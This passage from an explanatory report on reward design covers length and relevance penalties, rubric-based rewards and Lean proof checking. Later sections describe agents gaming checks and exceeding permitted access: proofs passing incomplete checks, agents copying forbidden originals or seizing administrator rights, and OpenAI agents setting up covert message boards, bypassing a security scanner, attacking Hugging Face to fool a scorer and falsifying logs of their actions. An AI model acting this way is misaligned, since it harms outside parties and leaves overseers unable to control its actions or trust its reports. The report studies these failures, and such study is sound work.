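The model in the first row lost a third of its accuracy because shorter, less accurate answers received a higher average reward. The penalty of 0.005 points per token came to about 0.39 points for each original answer and 0.15 for each short one. Shortening the answers lowered the accuracy score by 0.18 points but reduced the penalty by 0.25, so the average reward rose from roughly 0.15 to 0.21.

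The 7-billion-parameter model in the third row did much better, and Liu and colleagues credit the optimisation method rather than the penalty. With ordinary GRPO, accuracy fell steadily under the same limit. For nearly half the problems, all 16 answers scored zero at the start of training, mostly because they ran over the limit, so the model learned mainly from problems it could already solve briefly. The revised method discards problems whose answers all score the same and standardises rewards across the whole batch. With this method, the model used 69% fewer tokens across five mathematics benchmarks, and its accuracy did not fall on any of them.

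Much of the text the model stopped writing had not helped it reach an answer. On AIME, the average wrong answer shrank from 736 reasoning steps to 131, and the average correct answer from 245 to 108. The 8-billion-parameter model lost accuracy on two of the five benchmarks, which the researchers attribute to public training problems that were too easy for it. They recovered the lost accuracy by merging part of the trained model's changes into the original weights, but this made the answers somewhat longer.

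Problems also differ in how much reasoning they need. In the problem set that *The Halt Vector* examined, correct answers averaged about 2,300 tokens on easy problems and 7,400 on hard ones, so no single limit could suit both. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that penalizing every reasoning step equally severely reduced accuracy on AIME. Its own method, which varies the penalty between steps, cut average reasoning length from 4,676 tokens to 3,486 without losing accuracy. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) also reports shorter reasoning at the same accuracy, using a small penalty per token.

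*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that predicts search queries, warns that a model rewarded for reaching a target length, rather than penalized for excess length, can score well by repeating itself. It adds that a short output may mean either that the case was obvious or that the model guessed a popular query without using the input.

### A separate reward for relevance

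A relevance reward tries to charge only for the text that does not belong. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, tested one on a model that answered questions from supplied passages. Annotators marked three types of error in its answers: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; false or unverifiable statements; and missing information. A separate reward model learned to recognise each type. The relevance model gave +1 to each acceptable clause and −1 to each bad one. Apart from a KL penalty, training maximised

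0.3 × relevance + 0.5 × factual accuracy + 0.3 × completeness,

where relevance is a sum over clauses and accuracy a sum over sentences. To see what each reward contributed, the researchers removed them one at a time:

| Rewards used | Clauses scored relevant | Sentences scored accurate | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 179 |
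| Without accuracy | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the model copied large amounts of text from the passages because copying raised its completeness score. The relevance reward therefore had a large effect, but mainly by offsetting the completeness reward's incentive to copy. On the test questions, 51.3% of the clauses written by the model trained with all three rewards were relevant, the same percentage as before reinforcement learning. Ordinary RLHF, which uses one overall preference score, lowered the figure to 48.2%.

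Adding the scores also lets a high score on one measure offset a low score on another. An answer with 2 for quality and −1 for relevance gets the same total as one with 0.5 for each. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, propose transforming the scores so that those below a threshold count for more and those above it bring diminishing returns. Their preferred setting doubles negative scores and replaces positive ones with log(1 + score). If only the relevance scores in this example are transformed this way, the first answer's total falls to 0 and the second's to about 0.91.

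The idea was tested on harmful content, not irrelevant content. Excluding ties, a judge model found the new model's answers less harmful in 75% of comparisons, and the new model was no less helpful. But the effects of such formulas are hard to predict. When the formula kept the diminishing returns but not the doubling, the model began to dodge questions and became much less helpful.

### Rubrics and the content they leave out

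A rubric can name irrelevance as a fault. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula:

reward = (weight of desired features present + weight of unwanted features absent) / total weight.

Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of nine facts and one point for avoiding irrelevant material. A focused answer with seven of the facts scores (7 + 1) / 10 = 0.8. A sprawling answer with all nine facts and several tangents scores 9 / 10 = 0.9. The model can still gain by including everything that might count, despite the penalty for tangents.

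Mahmoud and colleagues used data in which every criterion had a positive weight, so the formula subtracted nothing for unwanted content. They trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong judge model, then used three leading models to check the results. The share of newly credited medical criteria that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

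The stronger judge made fewer mistakes in applying the rubric but could not make up for criteria the rubric lacked. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while those assessing the answers without it preferred the model from before training. After training, the answers were more complete but less relevant, concise and factually correct.

Models also learn to satisfy criteria without supplying the required content, so a rubric meant to keep answers useful can reward a new kind of padding. *MetaRubric* (2026) identifies "vacuous credit", in which a judge gives a high score to empty assurances, generic safety advice or defensive qualifications even though that content is missing.

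In another case, fixing one exploit led to a second. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers trained a model to write critiques of answers and rewarded it for covering the points that human critics had made. The model wrote far too many critiques, so the researchers switched to a measure that balances coverage against precision. After longer training, the model repeated identical critiques, and the researchers then told the judge to check for repetition first.

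Randomly changing a rubric's criteria during training makes any one shortcut less dependable. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a new random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. They scored the results with a stronger judge that was not used in training. On science questions, an 8-billion-parameter model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak when trained with the full rubric, and 16.4 points when trained with half the criteria removed. However, dropout cannot add a criterion for relevance if the rubric lacks one.

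### What penalties remove by mistake

Detectors of irrelevant text are least reliable on borderline cases. The relevance model that Wu and colleagues trained classified 69.6% of clauses correctly. All 20 of the mistakes they examined involved background information that people had either accepted as useful or rejected even though it was closely related to the question. The model had little difficulty with direct answers. A penalty based on such a detector will remove some helpful context along with the tangents.

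When the researchers raised the weight on relevance from 0.3 to 0.4, the share of relevant clauses rose from 51% to 64%, but the share of accurate sentences fell from 82% to 76%, and the completeness score fell from 0.14 to −0.23. They attribute these declines to the penalty discouraging the model from drawing on the passages, so that it answered more directly and made more mistakes.

Penalties can also discourage useful warnings. A developer who notices empty safety advice might penalise all safety advice, and a detector that checks only the topic would also flag a necessary warning about two drugs that interact. If the main grader gives no credit for the warning, even a small chance of a mistaken penalty lowers the model's expected reward for including it.

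A clarifying question can look like a failure to answer. Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child but doesn't mention the child's age or weight. If a grader scores only the next reply, asking for the missing facts might earn 0, while a guess earns 0.5 on average. If it scores the whole conversation, the question leads to a correct answer worth 1. A length penalty would lower even that score, because the question adds a turn. A program can confirm that a shortened formal proof still works, but the value of a question may become clear only when the user replies.

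Penalties can also discourage exploration before it has had time to improve answers. Liu and colleagues found that the usual limit on how far one update can move a token's probability often blocked updates to words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which tend to open a new line of reasoning. In a model that other researchers had trained with a length penalty, points with several plausible next words had become much rarer. When Liu and colleagues relaxed the limit for their own model, it kept such points and its answers still became shorter.

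An opening "Okay", like the goblins, is a problem only when it is frequent, but the formula Baldo and colleagues used penalised every instance. Their list of penalised habits for counselling also included asking several questions at once and offering the patient a choice between set options, though a counsellor might sometimes have good reason to do either. A penalty based on how often a habit appears across many replies would address the problem better.

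### Testing on tangents the penalty was not built for

An opening "Okay" is a nearly ideal target for a penalty because a judge can recognise it almost every time and no reply needs it. Unrequested history in an answer about tax law is harder to penalise well because it can take many forms and some readers need it to understand the rule. A penalty for such tangents has to work on examples its designers did not anticipate.

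A direct test of whether penalties remove off-topic output would start by giving that output a bonus of known size. For example, the grader might add 0.1 for each of twelve kinds of tangent, such as anecdotes, historical asides and lists of further tips. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and notes that nobody can observe true quality directly. Planting a known bias, which Yang and colleagues also describe in their review of related work, avoids part of this difficulty.

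The researchers would write penalties for six of the twelve kinds of tangent and train two models, only one of them with the penalties. Careful readers who don't know which model wrote each answer would then mark all twelve kinds in a random sample. The six unpenalised kinds should become more common in both models, since they still earn a bonus. If they increase less in the penalised model, it has learned something general about staying on the subject. If they increase equally, the penalties remove only the kinds they cover. If they increase more, the penalised model has replaced some kinds of tangent with others.

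The sample should also include requests that call for a warning, some background or a question back to the user. Suppose the penalised model wrote half as many tangents but left out a third of the necessary warnings. Counting only tangents would make the penalty look successful, although many users would be worse off.

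## What an exact checker settles in proof search

A penalty for tangents is only as reliable as the judge that applies it. In formal mathematics, part of the judging can be exact. If a theorem and its proof are written in a formal language, a program can decide whether the proof is correct, however long or strange it is. A proof that passes this check can still contain irrelevant material, but that material can do harm in far fewer ways.

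### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which people state theorems and write proofs that a computer can check. In the example below, the first line states that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. The next three lines prove it.

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  constructor
  exact h.right
  exact h.left
```

The symbol ∧ means "and", and h is the assumption that P and Q both hold. Each line of the proof is a tactic, a small program that changes what remains to be proved. The first tactic splits the goal into two subgoals, Q and P. The second tactic proves Q from the right half of h, and the third proves P from the left half.

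Some tactics are complicated programs that may contain bugs, so Lean does not rely on them for correctness. Tactics build a proof term, a data structure that encodes the whole argument from the axioms to the conclusion. A separate component, the kernel, then checks that term and should reject it if a faulty tactic built it wrongly. The kernel checks every step of the argument, unlike a coding agent's test suite, which tries a program only on selected inputs.

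People can leave a proof step for later by writing the placeholder "sorry", which Lean accepts with a warning. A file can therefore compile without proving its theorem, so anyone who uses Lean as a grader has to check for placeholders.

### Training a prover

*PhysProver* (2026) starts from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, an open model that already writes Lean proofs, and trains it further on physics with GRPO. The model writes several complete proofs of each formal statement. Each proof earns a reward of 1 if Lean verifies it and it contains none of three keywords that can leave a gap. Otherwise it earns 0.

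Because every accepted proof earns the same reward, GRPO has no minor preference to magnify, however much the proofs differ in length.

AlphaProof, a larger system from Google DeepMind, builds proofs one tactic at a time. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with 3 billion parameters that reads the current state of a proof, suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof needs. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean and mostly explores the branches that look closest to completion. When the search proves or disproves a statement, the network learns to predict the tactics that worked. The training program discards failed attempts.

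Training AlphaProof required far more formal problems than people had written, so a language model translated about 1 million problems in ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each problem. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems, after two to three days of extra training for each. A separate geometry system solved a fourth problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal.

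Provers have improved quickly since then. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (April 2026), AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent have each solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Another prover, Aristotle, reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO. Aristotle and AxiomProver have also each formalised solutions to open problems posed by Paul Erdős.

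### Why a tangent does little harm here

Suppose a prover adds an unneeded line to the example above, proving that 2 + 2 = 4. The proof still compiles and still earns a reward of 1. The extra line cannot help a false theorem pass, because it only proves something that already follows from the axioms. If the prover had tried to show that 2 + 2 = 5, that step would have failed, and so would the whole proof. An irrelevant step in an accepted Lean proof must therefore be true, a guarantee that most essay graders cannot give for irrelevant passages.

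The main drawback of an exact checker is the time it takes. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter provers with different limits on how long Lean could spend on each proof. A limit of 5 seconds gave the worst results, because even fairly simple proofs often took longer. A limit of 15 seconds gave the best balance and sometimes beat 30. Kim and Yun suspect that rejecting slow proofs steers the model towards shorter ones. If so, the time limit works as a mild length penalty, though it has no effect on padding that Lean can check quickly.

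An irrelevant step also changes nothing outside the proof. AlphaProof's actions are strings of text that Lean runs as tactics. The software can save a proof state, so the search program can return to it after a useless step, whereas an agent cannot take back an email it has sent. But Lean is also a general programming language, so the operator still has to isolate the computer it runs on.

### Correct proofs that nobody can read

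A reward for correctness alone does not depend on a proof's length or clarity. Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) found in *ProofOptimizer* that provers trained by reinforcement learning often write convoluted proofs, with redundant steps or powerful automation where a simple step would do. Seed-Prover's Lean proof of the first problem from the 2025 IMO runs to 4,357 lines and has 16 times as many characters as the version in ordinary language. Such proofs are hard to learn from, slow to check and less suitable for training other models.

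Gu and colleagues attribute padding to the reward, which measures only correctness. This explains why padding persists but not why it would increase, since training on average neither favours nor discourages steps that don't affect the result. Some redundant steps, however, may make a proof more likely to pass. A model that writes a whole proof before Lean checks it gets no feedback on which tactics work, so it may include several alternatives in case some fail. Training would then favour the extra tactics.

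Either way, the long proofs limit Drexler's claim that strong optimisation keeps a system focused on its task, because these provers became very good at proving theorems without learning to write concise proofs.

AlphaProof's reward discourages long proofs by subtracting one point for each tactic. But when a goal splits into subgoals, only the longest branch counts. If one branch takes ten tactics and the other takes four, adding six unneeded tactics to the shorter one doesn't lower the reward. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule because it encourages the system to split goals into parts of similar difficulty. The search also stops at the first proof it finds, even if a shorter one exists.

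Gu and colleagues instead shorten proofs after they are written. They first run a standard Lean tool that detects tactics with no effect. A 7-billion-parameter model then proposes shorter versions, Lean rejects any that no longer work, and the model starts again from the shortest valid version. They trained this model on 145,000 machine-written proofs, without human examples. In each round, the model wrote four simplifications of every proof and learned from the shortest correct one if it was at least 20% shorter than the original. They trained another version by reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to the fraction of the proof removed. A valid cut from 100 tokens to 60 would receive 0.4, and an invalid or longer proof would receive nothing.

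After repeated shortening, the results were:

| Source of proofs | Number | Average tokens before | After | Average reduction per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, mostly school competition problems | 194 | 334 | 75 | 87% |
| PutnamBench, undergraduate competition problems | 75 | 1,468 | 811 | 57% |
| Seed-Prover's proofs for the 2025 IMO | 4 | 22,665 | 11,737 | 49% |

These reductions came from the first version of the model. With one attempt per miniF2F proof, the version trained by reinforcement learning removed 64% of the length, compared with 49% for the first version. With 32 attempts, its advantage disappeared (71% compared with 72%) because its attempts had become less varied.

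Lean makes this kind of length penalty much safer than the ones developers apply to ordinary reasoning. A language model penalised for length may drop a reasoning step it needs, but here the original proof remains available if the shortened one fails Lean's check. The penalty can still favour inefficient proofs. Some shortened proofs took much longer to check because the model had replaced an efficient method with brute force. When Gu and colleagues minimised Lean's computing effort instead of proof length, this problem disappeared on miniF2F.

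Neither measure captures clarity. A one-line proof that calls a powerful automatic tactic is short but may teach the reader nothing. *FormalRewardBench* (2026), which claims to be the first benchmark for reward models that grade formal proofs, notes that the usual measures of success ignore proof quality.

### Giving each tactic its own reward

Lean reports where a proof fails, so a training program can reward single steps without needing people or another model to judge them. Kim and Yun built a reward of this kind, in which every tactic in a proof that compiles scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and everything from the error onwards scores −0.1. The training program subtracts the share of attempts that compiled from each score and applies the result to the tactic's first token, which usually names the method it uses. The whole proof also gets the ordinary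 advantage for its outcome.

If two of four attempts compile, each tactic in a successful proof gets an extra +0.5. In the failed proofs, tactics before the error get −0.55 and the rest get −0.6.

The table shows the percentage of theorems that each model proved within 64 attempts. ProofNet is a collection of undergraduate mathematics.

| Model and test | Before | Outcome reward only | Outcome and tactic rewards |
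|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, miniF2F | 56.7% | 57.9% | 59.2% |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 19.1% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, miniF2F | 57.2% | 57.4% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet | 17.7% | 17.6% | 18.5% |

The gains are modest, and some are within the variation between repeated evaluations. The placement of the credit also mattered. When Kim and Yun spread each tactic's credit over all its tokens, STP-Lean's score on miniF2F fell from 59.2% to 57.8%.

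This method identifies steps that fail but not unnecessary ones. In a successful proof, the unneeded line about 2 + 2 gets the same +0.5 as the step that solves the problem. Average proof length stayed stable during training, so the extra rewards did not cause padding in this experiment, but they did not discourage it either.

A training program could test for unnecessary steps by deleting each tactic in turn and running Lean again. If the proof still compiles, that tactic was unnecessary. The test would multiply the checking time, and it could miss steps that are redundant only as a group. But unlike grading an essay or a conversation, it requires no judgment about relevance.

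### When the checking software misses a gap

In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) found that some proofs had passed the usual checks without proving anything. They compared two ways of using the same models. In plain sampling, a model writes many independent proofs. In tree search, it also proposes proof plans, and a search program concentrates on those that lead to promising attempts.

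Vamshi and Yang's software compiled each proof and scanned it for the placeholder "sorry". They then used Lean to list the axioms behind every theorem that passed. Under certain conditions, one Lean feature could leave a step unproved without writing "sorry" where the scan would find it. The list of axioms still revealed the gap, because Lean treats an unproved step as an extra axiom.

For DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on the 659 problems of PutnamBench, the audit changed the results considerably:

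| Method and attempts per problem | Apparently solved | Removed by the audit | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Plain sampling, 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search, 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search, 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

Tree search produced more invalid proofs than plain sampling, but Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the counts to the search. They suggest only that it could multiply such proofs when a model already tends to write them. The proportions at 128 attempts support their caution, since the audit removed 44% of the apparent successes from plain sampling and 43% from tree search. The gap was wider at 32 attempts, with 31% removed from plain sampling and 41% from tree search, but these are small numbers from single runs.

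Search could still plausibly make the problem worse. The search program favours plans whose proofs compile, so a false success could direct more attempts towards the same trick. Testing this would require rerunning the search with the audit built into its reward.

The behaviour depends partly on the model, since the same audit found no such proofs from the two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B. DeepSeek had already reported the behaviour in its 7-billion-parameter model under an older version of Lean, and Vamshi and Yang found it persisted in the newer version they used. If a training program relied on the same incomplete check, each invalid proof would receive full reward, and training would reinforce the trick. Byrnes expects this behaviour from a model trained against a verifier.

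The fault lay in how the software used Lean, not in the kernel's logic. PhysProver, which starts from the same DeepSeek model, gives no reward to proofs containing keywords known to leave gaps, but a list of keywords catches only the tricks its designers know about. AlphaProof's stricter final check confirms that each finished proof depends on no axioms beyond three standard ones. The kernel itself could still contain an error, but it is one program that many people use and can inspect, whereas every new reward model has its own unknown faults.

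### Proving the wrong theorem

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether that statement expresses what somebody meant. Suppose a translator wants to state that any positive number whose square is 2 is irrational, but declares the number to be a whole number. No whole number has a square of 2, so the statement is vacuously true and easy to prove. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the proof would not show that the square root of 2 is irrational.

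Hubert and colleagues measured how often AlphaProof's translator made mistakes. A panel of about three Lean experts checked one translation of each of 50 IMO problems and 50 Putnam problems. The translator got 60% of the IMO problems and 64% of the Putnam problems right. Within the IMO set, it got 81% of the algebra problems right but only 33% of the combinatorics problems. Because each set had only 50 problems, the overall rates are uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way.

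Those mistakes remained after automatic screening, which included syntax checks and quick attempts to prove or disprove each translation. The figures date from before the 2024 IMO, and newer translators may do better.

A wrong translation does little damage during training, because it is still a definite mathematical statement that AlphaProof can learn from proving or disproving. It becomes harmful when someone treats the result as an answer to the original problem, which is why experts translated the 2024 IMO problems by hand. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists this mismatch between the translation and the original problem, along with incomplete tests and inaccurate simulators, among the faults that can keep rewards high while the system fails to do what people intended.

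### Proofs in ordinary language

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language. These proofs need no translation into a formal language, but an exact checker can't verify them. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade such proofs. It gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one. The researchers rewarded the grading model for matching mathematicians' scores.

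This left a loophole, because the grader could give a flawed proof the right score while reporting errors that were not there. Shao and colleagues trained another model to check whether the reported errors were real and justified the score. The average quality of the grader's reports, as rated by this second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grader's scores stayed as accurate as before.

The model that writes the proofs also has to assess them. Its reward, provided it follows the required format, is

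0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of self-assessment.

The second part depends on whether the model predicts the grader's score correctly and gives good reasons. If a proof deserves 0, the total is 0 when the model claims the proof is perfect, and 0.24 when it admits the flaws and describes them well. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The formula rewards honesty about mistakes as long as the grader recognises them.

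Using a large amount of computing power for each problem, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Human experts assessed the final proofs, so these results do not depend on the system's own grader.

Under the grading scale, omitting details can lower a proof's score from 1 to 0.5, but the definitions of the three levels include no deduction for a correct paragraph that the proof doesn't need. Training on these scores therefore encourages a model to explain too much. The model might also learn to write false steps that the grader tends to miss but Lean would reject.

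*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) cites work by Dang and colleagues, who documented systems that repeatedly revised a proof until they settled on a wrong solution. Both the model that wrote the solution and the system's own model grader judged it essentially correct.

*QED-Nano* (2026) trains a much smaller model that first learns from DeepSeekMath-V2's outputs. Its developers wanted a grader that agreed with human scores and was fast enough for a large training run, and they chose a 20-billion-parameter model partly for its speed. Developers who use a model as a grader may have to trade accuracy for speed. A short time limit can make Lean reject a valid proof, but not accept an invalid one.

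*LeanPRM* (2026) combines the two approaches by using Lean to help train a grader of ordinary-language proofs. A training proof counts as correct only if its Lean version compiles and another model confirms that the two versions match. The grader labels each step as correct or incorrect. Part of its reward is the share of correct steps it recognises multiplied by the share of incorrect steps it catches. If it accepts all the correct steps but flags only one of two errors, this part is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. If a proof has both kinds of step and the grader gives every step the same label, this part is 0. Lean cannot confirm that the formal and ordinary versions say the same thing, so the training labels still depend partly on a model's judgement.

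### Which feature carries the safety

Four features make proof search a bounded task. The complete check gets most of the credit, but its failures have been fairly harmless. When DeepSeek-Prover's invalid proofs got through, some theorems were wrongly counted as solved, but nothing outside the experiment changed. A mistranslated theorem has a similar effect, because the system correctly solves the wrong problem. A search without a definite end could waste a lot of computing power.

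Removing the limit on actions would be more dangerous, even with a perfect check. Like the sudoku check, Lean would not cover any emails a prover sent while working, so a habit of sending unnecessary messages could survive training just as unneeded lemmas do. The complete check lets people trust the theorem, but the limit on actions is what prevents side effects.

The check matters more for safety when people act on the result. Engineers have used proof assistants to verify critical software, including the C compiler CompCert. A false proof about such software could leave a dangerous fault in a working system, even if the prover never acted on anything outside Lean.

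Some developers are already training provers to call tools, as with Seed-Prover 1.5, which solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam. A tool that looks up known theorems adds little risk, but one that runs arbitrary programs or connects to the internet can have effects that no proof checker examines.

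## What changes when the system is an open-ended agent

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands on a computer. Developers can train one with automatic tests that the finished program must pass. These tests check only the program, not what else the agent did while producing it, whereas Lean checks every step of a finished proof.

### A coding agent that passes its tests

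Suppose an online shop charges the wrong tax on foreign orders, and a developer asks an agent to fix this. The agent corrects the faulty line and passes all 40 tests of the tax calculation, so it earns a reward of 1. During the same episode, it also does several things nobody requested.

| What the agent does | Effect on the score | Effect on other people |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the tax calculation | Raises it from 0 to 1 | The shop charges the right tax |
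| Reformats 12 unrelated files | None | A colleague has 12 more files to review |
| Updates a library that another team shares | None, if the 40 tests still pass | The other team's program may break |
| Deletes old logs to free up space | None | The logs are gone unless somebody kept a copy |
| Turns off a slow security check | None | Later faults may go unnoticed |
| Reports only the tax correction | None | The developer has no reason to look for the rest |

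On average, training neither encourages nor discourages an action that doesn't affect success, as with a useless tangent in an essay. But an agent's actions change the conditions it works under, so an unrequested action can easily affect its chances of success. For example, turning off the slow check leaves more time for the repair. If attempts that turn it off pass 75% of the time and otherwise similar attempts pass 65% of the time, the average reward differs by 0.1. Training will then reinforce turning off the check just as if a grader had given it a 0.1 bonus.

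Developers could catch part of this. Software teams usually keep a record of every change to their code, so a grader could deduct points for edits outside the tax calculation. But a proper fix sometimes requires changes to several files, and the record wouldn't show the deleted logs or an email to a supplier.

### How the four features of a bounded task fail

A bounded task has a fixed goal, but nobody could list everything an agent should leave alone. The developer who asked for the tax fix, for example, never mentioned the logs. Even an explicit instruction may conflict with another one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI told it to work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging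 service. The contest's instructions were to submit through GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions, after spending an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

A sudoku solver has a limited set of actions and can use them only to fill in the grid, but an open-ended agent's tools often have uses beyond the intended one. For example, OpenAI let agents without internet access download software from an internal package service, and agents that were supposed to work separately began using the service to leave one another messages.

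A definite end limits the number of chances to go wrong. If each step carries a 0.1% chance of an unwanted action, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one in n steps is

1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is about 2% for 20 steps and 63% for 1,000. The real risk may grow faster, because OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Earlier models that met a restriction simply stopped and returned to the user, while the long-running model often kept trying.

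The last feature is a complete check. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, published in August 2026, gives two examples from training in which the check covered the result but not how the agent reached it. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward. Another had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a particular update time, which the site did not let it set. It gave itself administrator rights on the computer, changed the time and received a positive reward. Both agents did to their surroundings roughly what the agent in the tax example did to the slow security check, and training reinforced this behavior.

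Approving each action separately would not fully replace checking the whole sequence of actions. In another of OpenAI's examples, the long-running model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model worked around the scanner and told the user it had done so. OpenAI concluded that every step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the outcome.

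### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on 20 July 2026. On the same day, its staff worked out that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face. The first warning signs had appeared in May.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents in training cannot get files that their tasks require. One leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file. |
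| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the resulting message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board. They advise that the test need not stop. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out the package service. OpenAI takes it offline and later rebuilds it, which erases the messages. |
| 7–8 July | Testing resumes, and agents set up a new message board. |
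| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| 19–20 July | A security alert prompts an investigation, and OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents. |

The attack came about six weeks after the message board was first seen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. According to OpenAI, the leaders who responded to the outage in July did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

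The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws. In each of its 898 tasks, the agent is given a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

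OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine about 1,300 transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the following:

| What the investigators counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Agents that used the message board | About 1,200 |
| Agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face | About 700 |
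| Share of the 533 agents active on the board around the start of the attack that joined it | Over 90% |
| Agents that showed clear interest in altering the record of their own actions | At least 20% |
| Transcripts in which the agent had falsified part of that record | About 7% |
| Transcripts in which the agent considered alerting a person | 3 to 6 |

None of the agents that considered alerting a person did so. These rates of unrequested action are high, but they cover only agents that had found the message board, so they are weak evidence about agents in general. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so no more than about 6% used the board. The investigators also relied heavily on AI models to read the transcripts, and they warn that those models made mistakes.

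Early reports said the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for these answers, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still lists the search for solutions online as a primary driver.

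METR found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary that the agents took less than four hours to develop a way to work out the flag for any task. They had also read the ExploitGym paper, which led them to expect that the scorer would reject flags not obtained by the intended method. They spent days trying to make a false solution look genuine, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI's version of the test did not check the method, so the agents could have submitted their flags at the start and received full marks.

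OpenAI's account is compatible with much of this. It reports that some agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the right flag, because they expected a stricter grader, and that none of this improved their scores. The accounts differ mainly in how much they emphasize finding solutions versus deceiving the scorer.

Many agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One reasoned that the attack was "outside intended scope", but that it should continue because the task was impossible and other agents were taking part. Others refused to join. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as manipulation of a real person. METR found that such objections rarely limited what the agents did.

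### What the incident shows about reward

The July attack happened during testing, which does not change a model's weights, so evidence about reward must come from earlier training. OpenAI found that, in a training run that contributed to the internal model, agents probed their surroundings for forbidden routes more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. The internal model had also trained during the weeks when the first message board existed.

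One would expect this pattern if reward had strengthened the habit, and the two training examples show that it sometimes did. But the pattern doesn't show how much of the increase came from reward, because a more capable model would find more forbidden routes even if it tried them no more often. To separate these effects, OpenAI would have to compare the average reward of attempts in which the model probed its surroundings with that of similar attempts in which it did not. METR could not examine the training because it was outside the agreed scope. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

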